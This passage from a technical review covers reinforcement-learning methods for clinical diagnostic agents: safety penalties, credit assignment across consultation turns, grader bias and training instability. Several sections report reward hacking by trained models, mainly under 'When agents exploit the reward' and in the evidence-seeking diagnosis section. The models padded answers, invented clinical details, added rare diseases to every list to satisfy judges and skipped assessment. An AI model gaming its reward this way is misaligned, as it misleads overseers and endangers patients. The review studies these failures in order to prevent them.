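| ResidencyRL | Subtracts 3 for a contraindicated action | 2.5 becomes −0.5 |
| Baichuan-M3 | Loses the weight of the criterion it breaks | 1 becomes 0.67 in the example above |

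The formula in *Baichuan-M3* is the most lenient, and adding more positive criteria would further shrink the share of the score lost to one dangerous act. HealthCraft's rule is the strictest and the easiest to defend clinically, but it can leave an agent with nothing to learn from. Dent found that on tasks with many steps, the models often met about half of the criteria but nearly always failed a safety-critical one. If every attempt in a GRPO group scores 0, all the advantages are 0 and the policy doesn't change.

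In ResidencyRL, if all four attempts at a case recommend the wrong drug, each loses 3 points and the differences between their scores stay the same. GRPO then reinforces the highest-scoring attempt, including its dangerous recommendation. The penalty teaches the agent to avoid the drug only when at least one of the four attempts avoids it.

A safety rule can also reward an agent for something it would have done anyway. Dent added ten tasks in which the agent should withhold a treatment or test. In a trial run, two frontier models met 92.9% of the criteria, but in four of six attempts they started an insulin infusion for alcoholic ketoacidosis, a metabolic disturbance that needs different treatment. Dent warns that training on these criteria would teach agents to avoid specific well-known errors without improving their clinical judgement.

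### When agents exploit the reward

*Baichuan-M3* reports that models trained with Baichuan's earlier, M2-style rubrics learned to raise their scores with long answers, defensive stock phrases and invented clinical details. The developers attribute this to the generator writing each rubric from the question alone. The rubric never changed in response to what the model did, so the model could learn what the rubric rewarded.

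M3's training added criteria based on the model's own answers. An automated system looks for high-scoring answers with hidden faults and drafts a criterion against each fault, which human experts then check. A new criterion is used only if the model breaks it often, and is dropped once the model stops breaking it. This keeps the reward focused on current problems, but a dropped criterion no longer discourages the old behaviour. M3 scores 65.1 on the public HealthBench test, compared with 60.1 for M2, but it is also a much larger model with other changes to its training, so the higher score is weak evidence that the new criteria helped.

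Penalising false statements created further loopholes. When M3 is trained to give health advice, rather than to conduct consultations, a fact checker splits each answer into claims and searches medical sources for each one. If the penalty depends on the share of claims that are false, a model can lower it by padding the answer with true but trivial statements, or avoid it by saying very little. The developers therefore merge repeated claims and give more weight to those central to the answer. They also apply almost none of the penalty until the rubric score passes about 0.75, and nearly all of it above 0.95.

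With this reward, the share of claims the checker marked false fell from 4.7% to 2.5%, but the HealthBench score also fell, from 66.2 to 65.1. The test used a more careful version of the same checker, so the test could miss errors that the training reward also missed. As a side effect, the late penalty leaves false statements in a poor answer almost unpunished.

This resembles the over-optimisation of reward models in RLHF, described in the background section. Unlike a typical RLHF reward model, a model grader with the case file can compare the agent's diagnosis with the true one. But it still scores communication, style and much of management by its own judgement of quality, which the agent can learn to exploit during training.

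Graders also make ordinary mistakes. When Dent had HealthCraft's grader assess the same criteria again, its verdicts matched only 77% of the time. Such inconsistency adds noise to training, but a consistent bias toward something other than good care is worse because the agent can learn to exploit it.

Liévin and colleagues found signs of such a preference in their own system. They had clinicians judge pairs of simulated consultations, one by the trained agent and one by its starting model, without knowing which was which. They then compared these judgements with the scores of a model grader, which rated each consultation from 1 to 5 against criteria for that case.

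In the 85 cases where clinicians preferred the trained agent, the grader scored it a median of 0.61 points higher than the starting model. In the other 12, where clinicians preferred the starting model or saw no difference, the grader still scored the trained agent a median of 0.31 points higher. An unbiased grader should have scored the two about equally in those cases, or the trained agent lower, so the bias is roughly 0.3 points, about half the typical gain.

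This estimate is rough because it comes from twelve cases, and clinicians may have cared about things the criteria left out. Liévin and colleagues think the likely cause is that the agent trained against similar automated scores. A different grader supplied the training reward, and that grader's bias could well be larger because the agent learned directly from its scores.

Several scores are also close to their maximum. On the simulated telehealth cases that clinicians designed, the average diagnosis score was already 4.98 out of 5 before training and rose to 5.00. The documentation score levelled off almost immediately during training. When every attempt gets nearly full marks on a dimension, that dimension adds about the same amount to each reward, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group average. The agent then learns almost nothing from that part of the rubric, even if a clinician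 could still tell a good note from an excellent one.

Clinicians also preferred the trained agent, in 87.6% of the 97 cases, which is Liévin and colleagues' best evidence that training did more than teach it to raise the grader's scores. The trained agent's lead in those scores was also significantly larger in the cases where clinicians preferred it, so the scores are informative. The agent probably improved, but by less than the grader's scores suggest.

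That reply covers a training run of only about 100 steps. A longer run would give the agent more opportunity to find the grader's weaknesses, and Liévin and colleagues leave open how far training on this kind of reward can go. They suggest updating the grader as the agent improves, much as Baichuan updates its criteria, but still consider outside clinical checks necessary to prevent shared blind spots.

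## Assigning credit to individual questions and tests

A score for a whole consultation does not show which questions contributed to it. Credit assignment is the task of working this out. Standard GRPO gives every message in a consultation the same credit. To improve on this, some developers add a reward for informative questions, and others compare the choices made at similar points in different attempts.

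### One reward shared by every question

Murphy and Saenz's simulated diagnosis task includes a patient with abdominal pain who, unknown to the agent, has an emergency. The best possible policy asks about four findings and then starts emergency treatment. The treatment earns 0.95 and each question subtracts 0.03, so this policy earns 0.83 in total. In six of its 12 attempts at this case, an agent trained only on the final reward asked one question and then admitted the patient to hospital, which earned 0.17.

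Suppose one attempt in a GRPO group of four follows the best policy and the other three take the shortcut. The mean reward is 0.335 and the standard deviation is about 0.286.

| Attempt | Questions | Decision | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Emergency treatment | 0.83 | +1.73 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 1 each | Hospital admission | 0.17 | −0.58 |

If the first attempt had also asked about an irrelevant finding, its reward would have fallen to 0.80, but the advantages would have stayed the same. Whenever one attempt in four earns a higher reward than the other three, and those three tie, dividing by the standard deviation produces these two advantages, whatever the size of the gap. The useless question would therefore have received +1.73, just like the four useful ones.

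GRPO can also penalise a good question. Suppose all four attempts opened with the same useful question. Their advantages sum to zero, so the question would get no net credit if the attempts were weighted equally, but the GRPO formula given earlier divides each attempt's contribution by its length. Suppose also that all messages are equally long, and that the successful attempt has five messages while the other three have two each. The opening question then gets 1.73/5, or 0.35, in its favour and 3 × 0.58/2, or 0.87, against it. The update makes the question less likely because three attempts stopped too soon after asking it.

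Over many cases, some of these errors average out, because useless questions turn up in bad attempts as well as good ones. A reward given only at the end of the encounter can therefore be enough for learning. Liévin and colleagues' agent improved with such a reward, in consultations that could run to 60 dialogue turns. But shared credit makes learning noisier, and the noise grows with the length of the encounter.

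Other clinical systems use the same scheme. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) copies the advantage from the final reward to every token the agent wrote. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) does the same for an agent that answers questions from health records by writing code. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it doesn't identify which search went wrong in a failed attempt.

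### Paying the agent for information

Murphy and Saenz tested whether an extra reward for informative questions would help. They trained MedGemma 4B, a medical language model, on their three synthetic tasks: acute diagnosis, prescription refills and blood thinner dosing. Because they knew every probability in these simulators, they could compare each trained agent with the exact best policy. Each training run used 300 generated cases, groups of eight attempts and 60 updates.

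The extra reward depends on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If $p(\mu)$ is the probability of each possible condition $\mu$, the entropy is $H(p)=-\sum_\mu p(\mu)\log p(\mu)$. It is zero when one condition is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Let $F_t$ be the findings known after question $t$. The credit for that question is the fall in entropy that its answer produces:

$$\Phi_t=H\big(p(\mu\mid F_{t-1})\big)-H\big(p(\mu\mid F_t)\big).$$

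The training reward for a dialogue with $n$ questions and final action $a$ is then

$$R_{\text{train}}=U(\mu,a)-0.03\,n+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Phi_t,$$

where $U(\mu,a)$ is the value of the action and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the credit. A repeated question earns no credit because its answer changes nothing.

Although the formula has a term for each question, the method does not give individual questions their own advantages. The software adds the credits together, and GRPO still spreads the total over every token. The intermediate entropies also cancel in the sum:

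$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Phi_t=H\big(p(\mu\mid F_0)\big)-H\big(p(\mu\mid F_n)\big).$$

The total therefore depends only on how much the uncertainty in the evidence falls from start to end. Adding a useless question to a dialogue with three useful ones leaves the information credit unchanged and incurs only the 0.03 penalty for asking it.

The idea comes from potential-based reward shaping, an older technique that leaves the best policy unchanged because the agent gives the credit back when the episode ends. Murphy and Saenz do not claim this property for their version, which could not work if it had it. Credit that the agent had to give back would add the same total to every attempt at a case, and GRPO would subtract that total with the group average. Information credit affects training only because it changes the goal, in effect by reducing the penalty for asking informative questions.

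Lower entropy is also an imperfect measure of a useful answer. In the earlier clinic example, the patient has a 0.1 probability of an emergency, so the entropy is 0.325. A negative test lowers the probability to 0.012 and the entropy to 0.066, so the reward for the test is 0.259. A positive test raises the probability to 0.5 and the entropy to 0.693, so the reward is −0.368, even though this is the result that changes the patient's care. A second positive result raises the probability to 0.9 and returns the entropy to 0.325, so the total reward for the two tests is zero.

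A question can't increase uncertainty on average over all patients, so its expected credit is never negative. But GRPO compares attempts at the same case, and in an emergency, an attempt that stops after uncovering the first warning sign can earn less information credit than one with no questions. Murphy and Saenz acknowledge that entropy does not measure a question's value for the decision. They suggest rewarding the probability that an answer changes the best action, or how much it reduces the expected loss from a wrong action.

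### What the agents learned in acute diagnosis

The researchers tested each agent on 60 new cases, with 12 attempts at each. They excluded the information credit from the scores, which were the value of the final action minus the penalty for asking questions. They also measured what they call support, the number of cases in which at least one of the 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the best policy's reward. Support measures whether an agent can produce a good dialogue, but not how often it does.

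| Training | Overall value | Value in emergencies | Support, moderate-risk cases | Support, emergencies | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward only (three runs) | 0.285 | 0.098 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| With information credit (three runs) | 0.313 | 0.157 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| Separate phases, after 40 updates | 0.329 | 0.248 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 4.4 |
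| Separate phases, after 60 updates | 0.304 | 0.158 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 5.0 |

The best policy asks about 3.9 questions, so the untrained model already asked too few, and outcome-only training reduced the number further. Overall value still rose by 0.034, but about 0.020 of that came from asking 0.7 fewer questions at 0.03 each, so the decisions themselves improved little. With information credit, overall value rose by 0.062. Only about 0.013 of that came from asking fewer questions, so the agent's decisions improved considerably more.

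The evidence is strongest for the 35 moderate-risk cases, where information credit raised support from 0.38 to 0.67. The difference in overall value is less certain because the results of the three runs with each method overlap. The emergency columns include only two patients. The untrained model could handle one of them, and support dropped to 0.33 because one of the three outcome-only runs lost that ability.

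Even with information credit, the agents asked only 1.1 to 1.5 questions in the two emergencies. The entropy problem may be part of the reason, because an alarming first answer can lower the credit, but the researchers did not test this.

Another approach separates evidence gathering from the decision. In the gathering phase, the model can ask questions but not act, and its reward depends on how well the findings identify the hidden condition. In the decision phase, the same model sees only those findings, and its reward is the value of the action it chooses. Each phase has its own advantages and updates, so a good question no longer loses credit because of a bad decision.

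After 40 updates, this agent could handle both emergencies, but the researchers chose that point by looking at the test cases. After 60 updates, it could again handle only one, and it had become too thorough with patients who had nothing seriously wrong. In the checkpoint analysis, support in those cases fell from 0.48 to 0.04 because each unnecessary question moved the reward further from the best policy's. The researchers trained this agent only once, as they did all the agents in the dosing, refill and repair experiments.

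### How large the credit should be

The dosing task shows how sensitive the method is to $\lambda$. A useful question in this task lowers the entropy by about 0.33, so the agent's net penalty for asking it is roughly $0.03-0.33\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Net cost of a useful question | Average questions | One-question rate | Overall value | Value in patients at high risk of clots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
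| Untrained model | – | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 | 0.396 |
| 0 | 0.030 | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 | 0.627 |
| 0.03 | 0.020 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 | 0.825 |
| 0.1 | −0.003 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | −0.036 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 | 0.446 |

With $\lambda=0.03$, the penalty for asking a useful question is still larger than the reward, and the agent stops early. With $\lambda=0.2$, the reward for each useful question is larger than the penalty, and the agent asks too many. At $\lambda=0.1$ the two nearly balance, and the agent asks an average of 2.67 questions, close to the best policy's 2.8.

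The agent's procedure was poor despite that average. It still stopped after one question in 62% of dialogues, so the rest must have averaged more than five, in a task with only six findings to ask about. The agent's overall value was also lower than before training. Murphy and Saenz attribute the lack of improvement to the task's small adaptive gap, meaning that asking questions has limited benefit over taking a fixed action.

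The agents that asked the fewest questions had the highest overall values and did best with patients at high risk of clots. The researchers consider this an exploit, because an agent that tends to choose strong treatment will do well with those patients without assessing them, although one could argue that the agent was maximizing its reward as intended. The differences in overall value between the lowest $\lambda$ settings are tiny, and only six test patients had a high risk of clots. The experiment gives better evidence that $\lambda$ controls the number of questions than that any setting improves dosing.

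### Starting from a supervised model

Developers usually teach a model by imitation before they start reinforcement learning. For the refill task, the researchers first trained the model on 800 example dialogues. It learned to ask more questions, and its value in high-risk cases rose from 0.151 to 0.195. But its overall value fell from 0.386 to 0.318 because it investigated many low-risk requests too thoroughly.

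Reinforcement learning then reversed this. With only the outcome reward, the average number of questions fell from 2.8 to 1.3. Overall value rose to 0.431, but high-risk value fell to 0.032, well below the untrained model's. With information credit, high-risk value was still 0.205 at an early checkpoint but fell to 0.043 by the end of training.

This loss does not show in the average because only seven of the 60 cases were high-risk. Outcome-only training lowered the value of each high-risk case by 0.163, but this lowered the overall average by just 0.019, which the improvement on ordinary requests easily outweighed.

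To test whether reinforcement learning could also repair a gap in the supervised examples, the researchers removed 70% of the emergency dialogues from the training data for acute diagnosis. The resulting model did well overall but badly in emergencies, where its average value was −0.285. It could still treat them correctly, since at least one of its 12 attempts at each emergency came close to the best policy.

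| Training after the incomplete examples | Overall value | Value in emergencies | Support, emergencies | Support, low-risk cases | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.337 | −0.285 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 3.0 |
| With information credit | 0.236 | 0.092 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| Separate phases | 0.292 | 0.040 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 4.3 |

Both methods avoided the worst outcomes in emergencies more often, but neither got the model to follow the correct procedure reliably. This test had 14 emergencies among 200 cases, so its evidence is somewhat stronger than that of the earlier comparison, which was based on two emergencies. When the researchers removed all the emergency dialogues, the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no successful attempts to reinforce. The researchers suggest adding targeted examples or including more high-risk cases in training. Either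 seems more promising than relying on a better reward to restore behaviour that the model rarely or never produces.

### Comparing choices made at similar points

Information credit changes the reward for a whole dialogue, while other methods keep a single final reward but divide it more carefully among the steps. *SALT* (2025), which was not designed for medicine, joins several attempts at a task into a graph and merges their shared steps. Each merged step gets the average advantage of the attempts that share it, while a distinct step keeps the advantage of its own attempt. In the abdominal pain example, an opening question shared by all four attempts would get the average of +1.73 and three values of −0.58, which is zero. In a real conversation, the software would first have to recognise differently worded questions as the same step.

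Group-in-group policy optimisation (GiGPO) compares what different attempts did after reaching a similar point. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) adapted it to diagnosing rare diseases in *TrustMed-RL*. They turned published case reports into simulated encounters, in which an agent interviews the patient, chooses among 21 physical examinations and 42 tests, and consults specialists who interpret the results. An encounter typically takes 20 to 30 decisions.

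For each update, the agent makes nine attempts at each of 16 cases. The software calculates an advantage for every attempt, as in GRPO. It then groups decisions from different attempts at the same case by the phase of the consultation, the progress made and the status of the evidence. Within each group, it compares the final rewards, discounted by 1% for every remaining step. A decision that did better than the others in its group gets a positive step advantage, which the software adds to the advantage of the whole attempt. If a group has too few decisions, its decisions get a step advantage of zero.

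In an invented example, an agent makes four attempts at a case, and in each it finishes taking the patient's history without a scan report. In attempts 1 and 2, it then orders a scan and eventually earns a reward of 0.9. In attempts 3 and 4, it guesses a diagnosis and earns 0.1. In attempt 1, the agent also asks a useless question between the scan and the diagnosis.

| Point reached | Next action | Whole-attempt advantage | Step advantage | Total |
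|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scan report | Attempts 1 and 2 order a scan | +1 | about +1 | about +2 |
| No scan report | Attempts 3 and 4 guess | −1 | about −1 | about −2 |
| Scan report available | Attempt 1 asks a useless question | +1 | −0.04 | +0.96 |
| Scan report available | Attempt 2 gives its diagnosis | +1 | +0.04 | +1.04 |

The scan gets about twice as much credit as the useless question, whereas GRPO would treat them equally. The useless question still gets substantial positive credit from the whole-attempt advantage, so GiGPO only reduces the problem. The step advantages after the scan are small because the software never divides by a standard deviation below 0.125. Without that minimum, the trivial difference between the two discounted rewards would produce step advantages of −1 and +1. The table leaves out a 20% increase that the researchers apply to whole-attempt credit for correct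 diagnoses.

GiGPO assumes that decisions in the same group are comparable. Two attempts may have reached the same phase with the same amount of evidence, but the model may have learned the name of the patient's drug in one and about her dental work in the other. The first attempt is likely to go better whatever the model does next, so its next action would get credit for an earlier question. Stricter grouping would reduce this error but leave more decisions with no others to compare them with.

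### What TrustMed-RL gained

The reward in Zhan and colleagues' system also encourages the agent to obtain evidence before it gives a diagnosis. If $d$ is the score for the diagnosis, from 0 to 1, and $c$ is the share of available image-based specialist reports that the agent obtained, then

$$R=d\left(0.10+0.90\sqrt{c}\right).$$

A correct diagnosis earns 0.10 without any of these reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them, and 1 with all of them. A wrong diagnosis earns nothing, however many reports the agent has, whereas Murphy and Saenz's agents receive information credit even when the final action is wrong. The formula gives every report equal weight and includes no penalty for tests, so an agent has an incentive to order every test.

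The researchers first fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on consultations generated by larger models, then trained it with either GRPO or GiGPO. They tested it on 2,500 simulated cases. They used language-model judges, supported by databases of disease names, to check whether each diagnosis was correct.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Correct, with at least half of the test findings | Test findings obtained | Work-up turns | Actions that revealed something new |
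|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 24.7% | 18.8% | 57.1% | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 34.5% | 30.8% | 73.9% | 18.3 | 9.1 |
| GiGPO | 37.1% | 32.5% | 73.2% | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o | 37.9% | 25.7% | 53.5% | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5 | 54.2% | 43.2% | 62.8% | 12.8 | 8.5 |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped this small model and brought its accuracy close to that of GPT-4o, which is much older than today's best systems. The accuracy measure is lenient because it accepts a match on the core of a disease and ignores additional wrong diagnoses. When only complete matches counted, the GiGPO-trained model scored 15.3% and GPT-4o scored 20.8%.

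Step-level credit accounted for only a small part of the improvement. In a separate comparison on cases that earlier tests had classed as solvable, accuracy was 27.9% after supervised training, 40.0% with GRPO and 41.7% with GiGPO. On the cases classed as unsolvable, GRPO did slightly better than GiGPO, at 11.0% against 10.2%. GRPO also obtained slightly more findings and scored higher on MTMedDialog, a set of medical dialogues from outside the training data (49.5% against 48.7%). Step-level credit probably helps a little in this environment, but the advantage does not appear on every measure.

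The agents also became less efficient. Compared with supervised training, GiGPO added more than seven work-up turns per case but less than one action that revealed anything new. The agents became worse at noticing faulty evidence too. The share of images of the wrong body part that they caught fell from 73.3% to 52.6% with GiGPO and to 60.6% with GRPO. Zhan and colleagues think this may be because the training signal did not distinguish well enough between kinds of image error.

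Two senior physicians reviewed 200 encounters and gave 83% of them at least four out of five for basing the diagnosis on evidence. This supports the claim that correct answers usually came from sensible use of the findings. But the sample included only encounters whose diagnoses the automatic scoring had accepted, so it provides little evidence about how the agent reasons when it is wrong.

### Scoring each step separately

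GRPO can also work on one decision at a time. The software stops at a given point in a case, samples several possible next actions, scores each one and compares the scores. Because all the actions start from the same record, this avoids GiGPO's problem of matching points that only look alike. However, each step needs its own score, which must reflect how the step affects the rest of the case.

*Salus* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides diagnosis into three roles. One lists the diseases that could explain the patient's record, one decides whether to continue testing or give a diagnosis, and one proposes the next tests. According to the *Salus 7B* model page on Hugging Face, a single seven-billion-parameter model performs all three roles under different instructions. It is trained with supervised examples and GRPO, using rewards that discourage settling on a diagnosis too early and improve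 the list of possible diseases. Liévin and colleagues describe the method as step-wise GRPO, using about 8,600 cases based on health records.

This division makes credit easier to assign, because a poor choice of test need not reduce the reward for a good list of diseases. It also assumes that better performance in each role adds up to a better diagnosis. On the complex cases in its developers' own benchmark, Salus named the correct diagnosis first 83.6% of the time, compared with 80.3% for GPT-5.2 and 71.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of step-wise training. Isolating it would require a comparison with the same model trained on the same cases with one reward for the whole encounter.

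A step's score can also come from a judge. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to diagnose disease from a patient's history and a description of tissue under the microscope. The model lists possible diagnoses and requests further tests. If a larger language model judges that those tests could distinguish between the listed diagnoses, the response earns a bonus of 0.1, compared with up to 1 for the diagnosis itself.

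This bonus doesn't require exact probabilities, which are unavailable for real diseases. It also depends on the request, not the result, so a test earns the same bonus even if it produces an alarming finding. But because the judge assesses whether a test seems sensible, a model can learn to request standard tests that contribute little in the case at hand. Hua and colleagues saw models exploit the diagnosis reward in a similar way, by adding rare diseases to every list or naming categories so broad that the judge accepted them as matches. The researchers added a penalty and gave the judge stricter instructions.

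*EvoClinician* (2026) uses a judge's scores without changing the model's parameters. After each encounter, the judge, a language model, labels every action, for example as high-yield, inefficient or a critical error, and explains why. Another language model uses these labels to revise the agent's prompt and memory. The critique can identify a single bad question directly, but its quality depends on how accurately the judge assesses the case in hindsight.

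The trained model may provide step scores. Oh and colleagues' result, described earlier, relates an action's advantage to the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. They used this ratio in non-clinical tasks to choose the best of eight attempts and to find the step where a group of agents went wrong. Like self-distillation, which the next section discusses, it gives feedback on individual tokens without human labels. In a clinical agent, though, the ratio would reproduce whatever training had taught, so if the agent had learned to skip questions in emergencies, skipping them would be scored as progress.

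## Why multi-turn training becomes unstable, and what steadies it

In agentic RL, the policy generates the consultations it learns from, so credit-assignment errors can compound. If one update makes a useful question less likely, the next batch contains fewer consultations with that question, and later updates have fewer chances to correct the error. The policy can then settle on a poor strategy or alternate between strategies, or training can fail altogether.

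### Signs of instability

The average reward can hide these problems. In Murphy and Saenz's experiments, it rose while outcome-only training taught the agents to ask fewer questions. Developers also track response length, the share of responses cut off at the token limit, the number of turns and tool calls per encounter, and the KL divergence from the starting model. Repeating a run with different random seeds, the numbers that fix its random choices, shows how much the results vary by chance.

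Training is supposed to change behaviour, so movement in these measures is not necessarily a fault. A longer consultation, for example, may be a better one. It is worrying when a measure swings widely, or keeps moving in one direction, while accuracy on held-out cases stalls or falls.

### Three failures in Healthcare AI GYM

Jeong describes such failures in detail in *Healthcare AI GYM for Medical Agents* (2026). The paper's environment has 3,631 tasks in ten clinical domains, including triage, drug interactions, psychiatry and obstetrics. The agent can use 135 tools, for example to look up a patient's laboratory results, calculate a risk score or search 828,000 passages of medical text. An episode ends when the agent submits an answer or runs out of turns.

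The reward comes at the end and combines several scores. Accuracy has a weight of 0.25, safety 0.20, and format and coherence 0.10 each. The agent's procedure, mainly whether it made the expected tool calls, has a weight of 0.20, and case-specific criteria, where these exist, have a weight of 0.15. A critical safety violation, such as ignoring a contraindication, caps the total at 0.1.

Jeong trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, for up to 60 steps without a supervised warm start and identified three failures. In the first, responses grow towards the limit of 12,288 tokens. Jeong suggests that without feedback along the way, the model writes more to cover more possible answers. In the second, the agent makes fewer tool calls and writes long monologues instead. These two failures can reinforce each other, because a longer monologue leaves less room for tool calls.

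The third failure involves distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher model's token probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token, so the student gets feedback on its own behaviour. Jeong uses self-distillation, in which the teacher is a version of the student. According to Jeong, such a teacher goes out of date faster in multi-turn training than in question answering because many more trajectories are possible.

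Jeong compared plain GRPO with four versions of distillation, each of which changes or adds one component.

| Training | Accuracy on 307 held-out tasks | Turns per episode | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | – | – |
| Plain GRPO | Peak of 62.0% at step 55 | – | Length swings between 7,700 and 10,800 tokens |
| Teacher periodically replaced by the student | Falls from 56.9% to 49.3% | Fall from 7.65 to 5.52 | Divergence from the teacher drops from 2.637 to 0.343 at a replacement |
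| Slowly averaged teacher | 53.8% at step 40 | Fall from 7.82 to 6.23 | Divergence grows smoothly |
| Averaged teacher with hints about the outcome | 54.5% at steps 10–20, later 49.0% | – | 91.7% of responses hit the length limit by step 40 |
| Averaged teacher, hints and a length-based reward | 61.1% at step 60 | 7.0 to 7.4 | Length stays between 5,700 and 9,300 tokens |

When the student's parameters replace the teacher's, the two models become nearly identical, and the teacher has almost nothing left to correct. Jeong attributes the decline in the first distillation run to this sudden loss of guidance. Averaging avoids this, but the number of turns still falls. Hints help at first, but they also seem to encourage long explanations, which the software eventually cuts off before the agent can finish.

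### How the remedy works

Jeong calls the complete method turn-level truncated on-policy distillation (TT-OPD). At each training step, the student attempts each task several times, and the software discards tasks on which the attempts all succeeded or all failed.

It then scores each attempt by correctness and length. If $L$ is the response length and $L_{\max}$ the limit, a correct answer earns

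$$R=R_{\max}-\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{2}\left(1-\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right).$$

The reward falls from $R_{\max}$ for a very short response to $R_{\min}$ for one at the token limit. If that limit is 12,288, a correct response of 5,700 tokens loses about 44% of that range, and one of 9,300 tokens loses about 86%. Wrong answers also score lower as they get longer, and responses that the software cuts off receive a separate penalty.

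Next, the teacher receives the student's trajectory with a hint about its outcome. For a success, the hint might be "Reasoning appears sound", and for a failure, "Revisit the differential diagnosis". The student never receives the hint. For each token in each turn, the software compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's and adds the following term to the GRPO loss:

$$L_{\text{distill}}=4\sum_t\frac{1}{|a_t|}\sum_k D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t,a_t^{<k})\,\Big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid h_t^{+},a_t^{<k})\Big).$$

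Here $a_t^{<k}$ is the part of the agent's message written before token $k$, and $h_t^{+}$ is the history with the hint added. "Truncated" means the sum leaves out turns beyond the context limit.

Suppose the student diagnoses an allergy in the woman with swollen lips without asking for the name of her pill. After the corrective hint, the teacher may give more probability to a question about her medicines, and the loss pulls the student towards it. However, the hint applies to the whole attempt, so the teacher has to infer which turn went wrong, and it is only a version of the same nine-billion-parameter model as the student.

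Finally, every five steps, the software moves the teacher's parameters $\theta_T$ slightly towards the student's parameters $\theta_S$:

$$\theta_T\leftarrow0.995\,\theta_T+0.005\,\theta_S.$$

### What the comparison can explain

The complete method kept responses shorter than plain GRPO did, but it was not more accurate during training. Its best reported result was 0.9 points lower than plain GRPO's, or about three tasks out of 307. Jeong reports no repeated runs with different seeds, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

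The worst declines all occurred in runs that included distillation. Plain GRPO's response length swung up and down, but its accuracy did not collapse. The reported drops in turn count also came from distillation runs, and the agent still averaged more than five turns in those runs, so "single-turn monologues" overstates the change. The experiments show that incomplete versions of the remedy can fail badly, but they are weaker evidence that end-of-episode rewards alone cause the same failures.

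The experiments did not test plain GRPO with the length-based reward and no teacher. Adding that reward was the last change, and it turned a failing run into a successful one. The reward might have controlled response length just as well without distillation.

The settings also cast doubt on the idea that the teacher failed because it was out of date. The averaging formula updates the teacher only 12 times in 60 steps, so the starting model's parameters still have a weight of about 94%. The averaged teacher is then close to the starting model with a hint added, and the distillation term resembles the drift penalty that InstructGPT used. Yet the averaged teacher worked better than the periodically replaced teacher, which was sometimes much more up to date.

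Jeong's description of this part of the method is somewhat unclear. It also includes copying the student's parameters into the teacher every 30 steps as a fallback, although this operation was blamed for the first distillation run's decline. The published algorithm omits the copy, and the reported divergence grew smoothly from 0.001 to 1.063 over the 60 steps, which is hard to reconcile with a full copy halfway through.

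With the averaged teacher, accuracy rose, dipped and rose again. Jeong explains this by comparing the teacher to a spring that pulls the student back harder the further it strays. But plain GRPO, which had no such teacher, followed a similar sawtooth pattern. Ordinary noise in training and testing could explain much of the pattern.

### Longer consultations without a collapse

When Liévin and colleagues trained their agent with GRPO and no distillation teacher, the median consultation grew from about 18 turns to 23 by training step 100, and the usual range moved from 13–24 turns to 16–32. The agent also wrote more private reasoning before each message. The total number of steps per consultation, which counts reasoning, messages and tool calls separately, grew and then settled at about 52.

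Different parts of the reward improved at different speeds. The history-taking score started lowest, rose fastest and levelled off after about 75 steps, while the communication score was still rising slowly at the end. Liévin and colleagues interpret the wider range of consultation lengths as a sign of exploration. It also means more consultations ran past 30 turns, where the length penalty begins, so the agent had not fully learned to control their length.

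Several differences from Jeong's experiments could explain why this agent took more turns instead of fewer, including its greater need to gather information. Liévin and colleagues' agent can sometimes open a chart with background data, but it has to ask the patient about the current illness, and its reward gives separate credit for a thorough history. In Jeong's validation set, 149 of the 307 tasks are medical questions, which usually come with the facts needed to answer them. Using fewer tools on such questions may do little harm, and tool use lowered the untrained model's scores on some examination questions.

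The length penalties also differ. Liévin and colleagues penalise turns above 30 but not private reasoning, so the agent can think at length and still ask questions. Jeong's length-based reward counts tokens and starts to fall immediately. Plain GRPO has no length penalty.

Model and scale may also matter. Gemini 3.5 Flash was probably much better at long conversations before training than a nine-billion-parameter model. It also had about 57,000 cases available for training, whereas Jeong used 2,657 training tasks. No experiment has changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed. Liévin and colleagues' curves show variation between consultations rather than between repeated training runs, and they cover only about 100 steps, so training could still break down later.

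### Starting from supervised trajectories

A supervised warm start might steady training by teaching the model workable behavior before it explores. *MedAction* evaluates several versions of this step before GRPO. The supervised examples come from two larger models, GPT-5.4-mini and Baichuan-M3, which ordered tests in the simulated cases.

The researchers compared two ways of presenting these examples. In trajectory-level fine-tuning, each complete encounter is one training sequence, and the loss is computed only on the agent's tokens. In turn-level fine-tuning, each turn is a separate example. The model receives everything known so far and learns to produce the teacher's next test order and diagnosis.

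They also compared two filters. The simpler one keeps only trajectories that end in the correct diagnosis. The other can keep the good opening of an encounter that later went wrong. It uses medical knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked diseases and tests, to count the links between the agent's current leading diagnosis and the true one. It cuts off a trajectory after the last turn at which the leading diagnosis was at least as close to the true one as the agent's first guess was. It also removes turns whose tests have little connection to the changes in diagnosis that followed.

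| Filter | Format | 9B after fine-tuning | 9B after RL | 27B after fine-tuning | 27B after RL |
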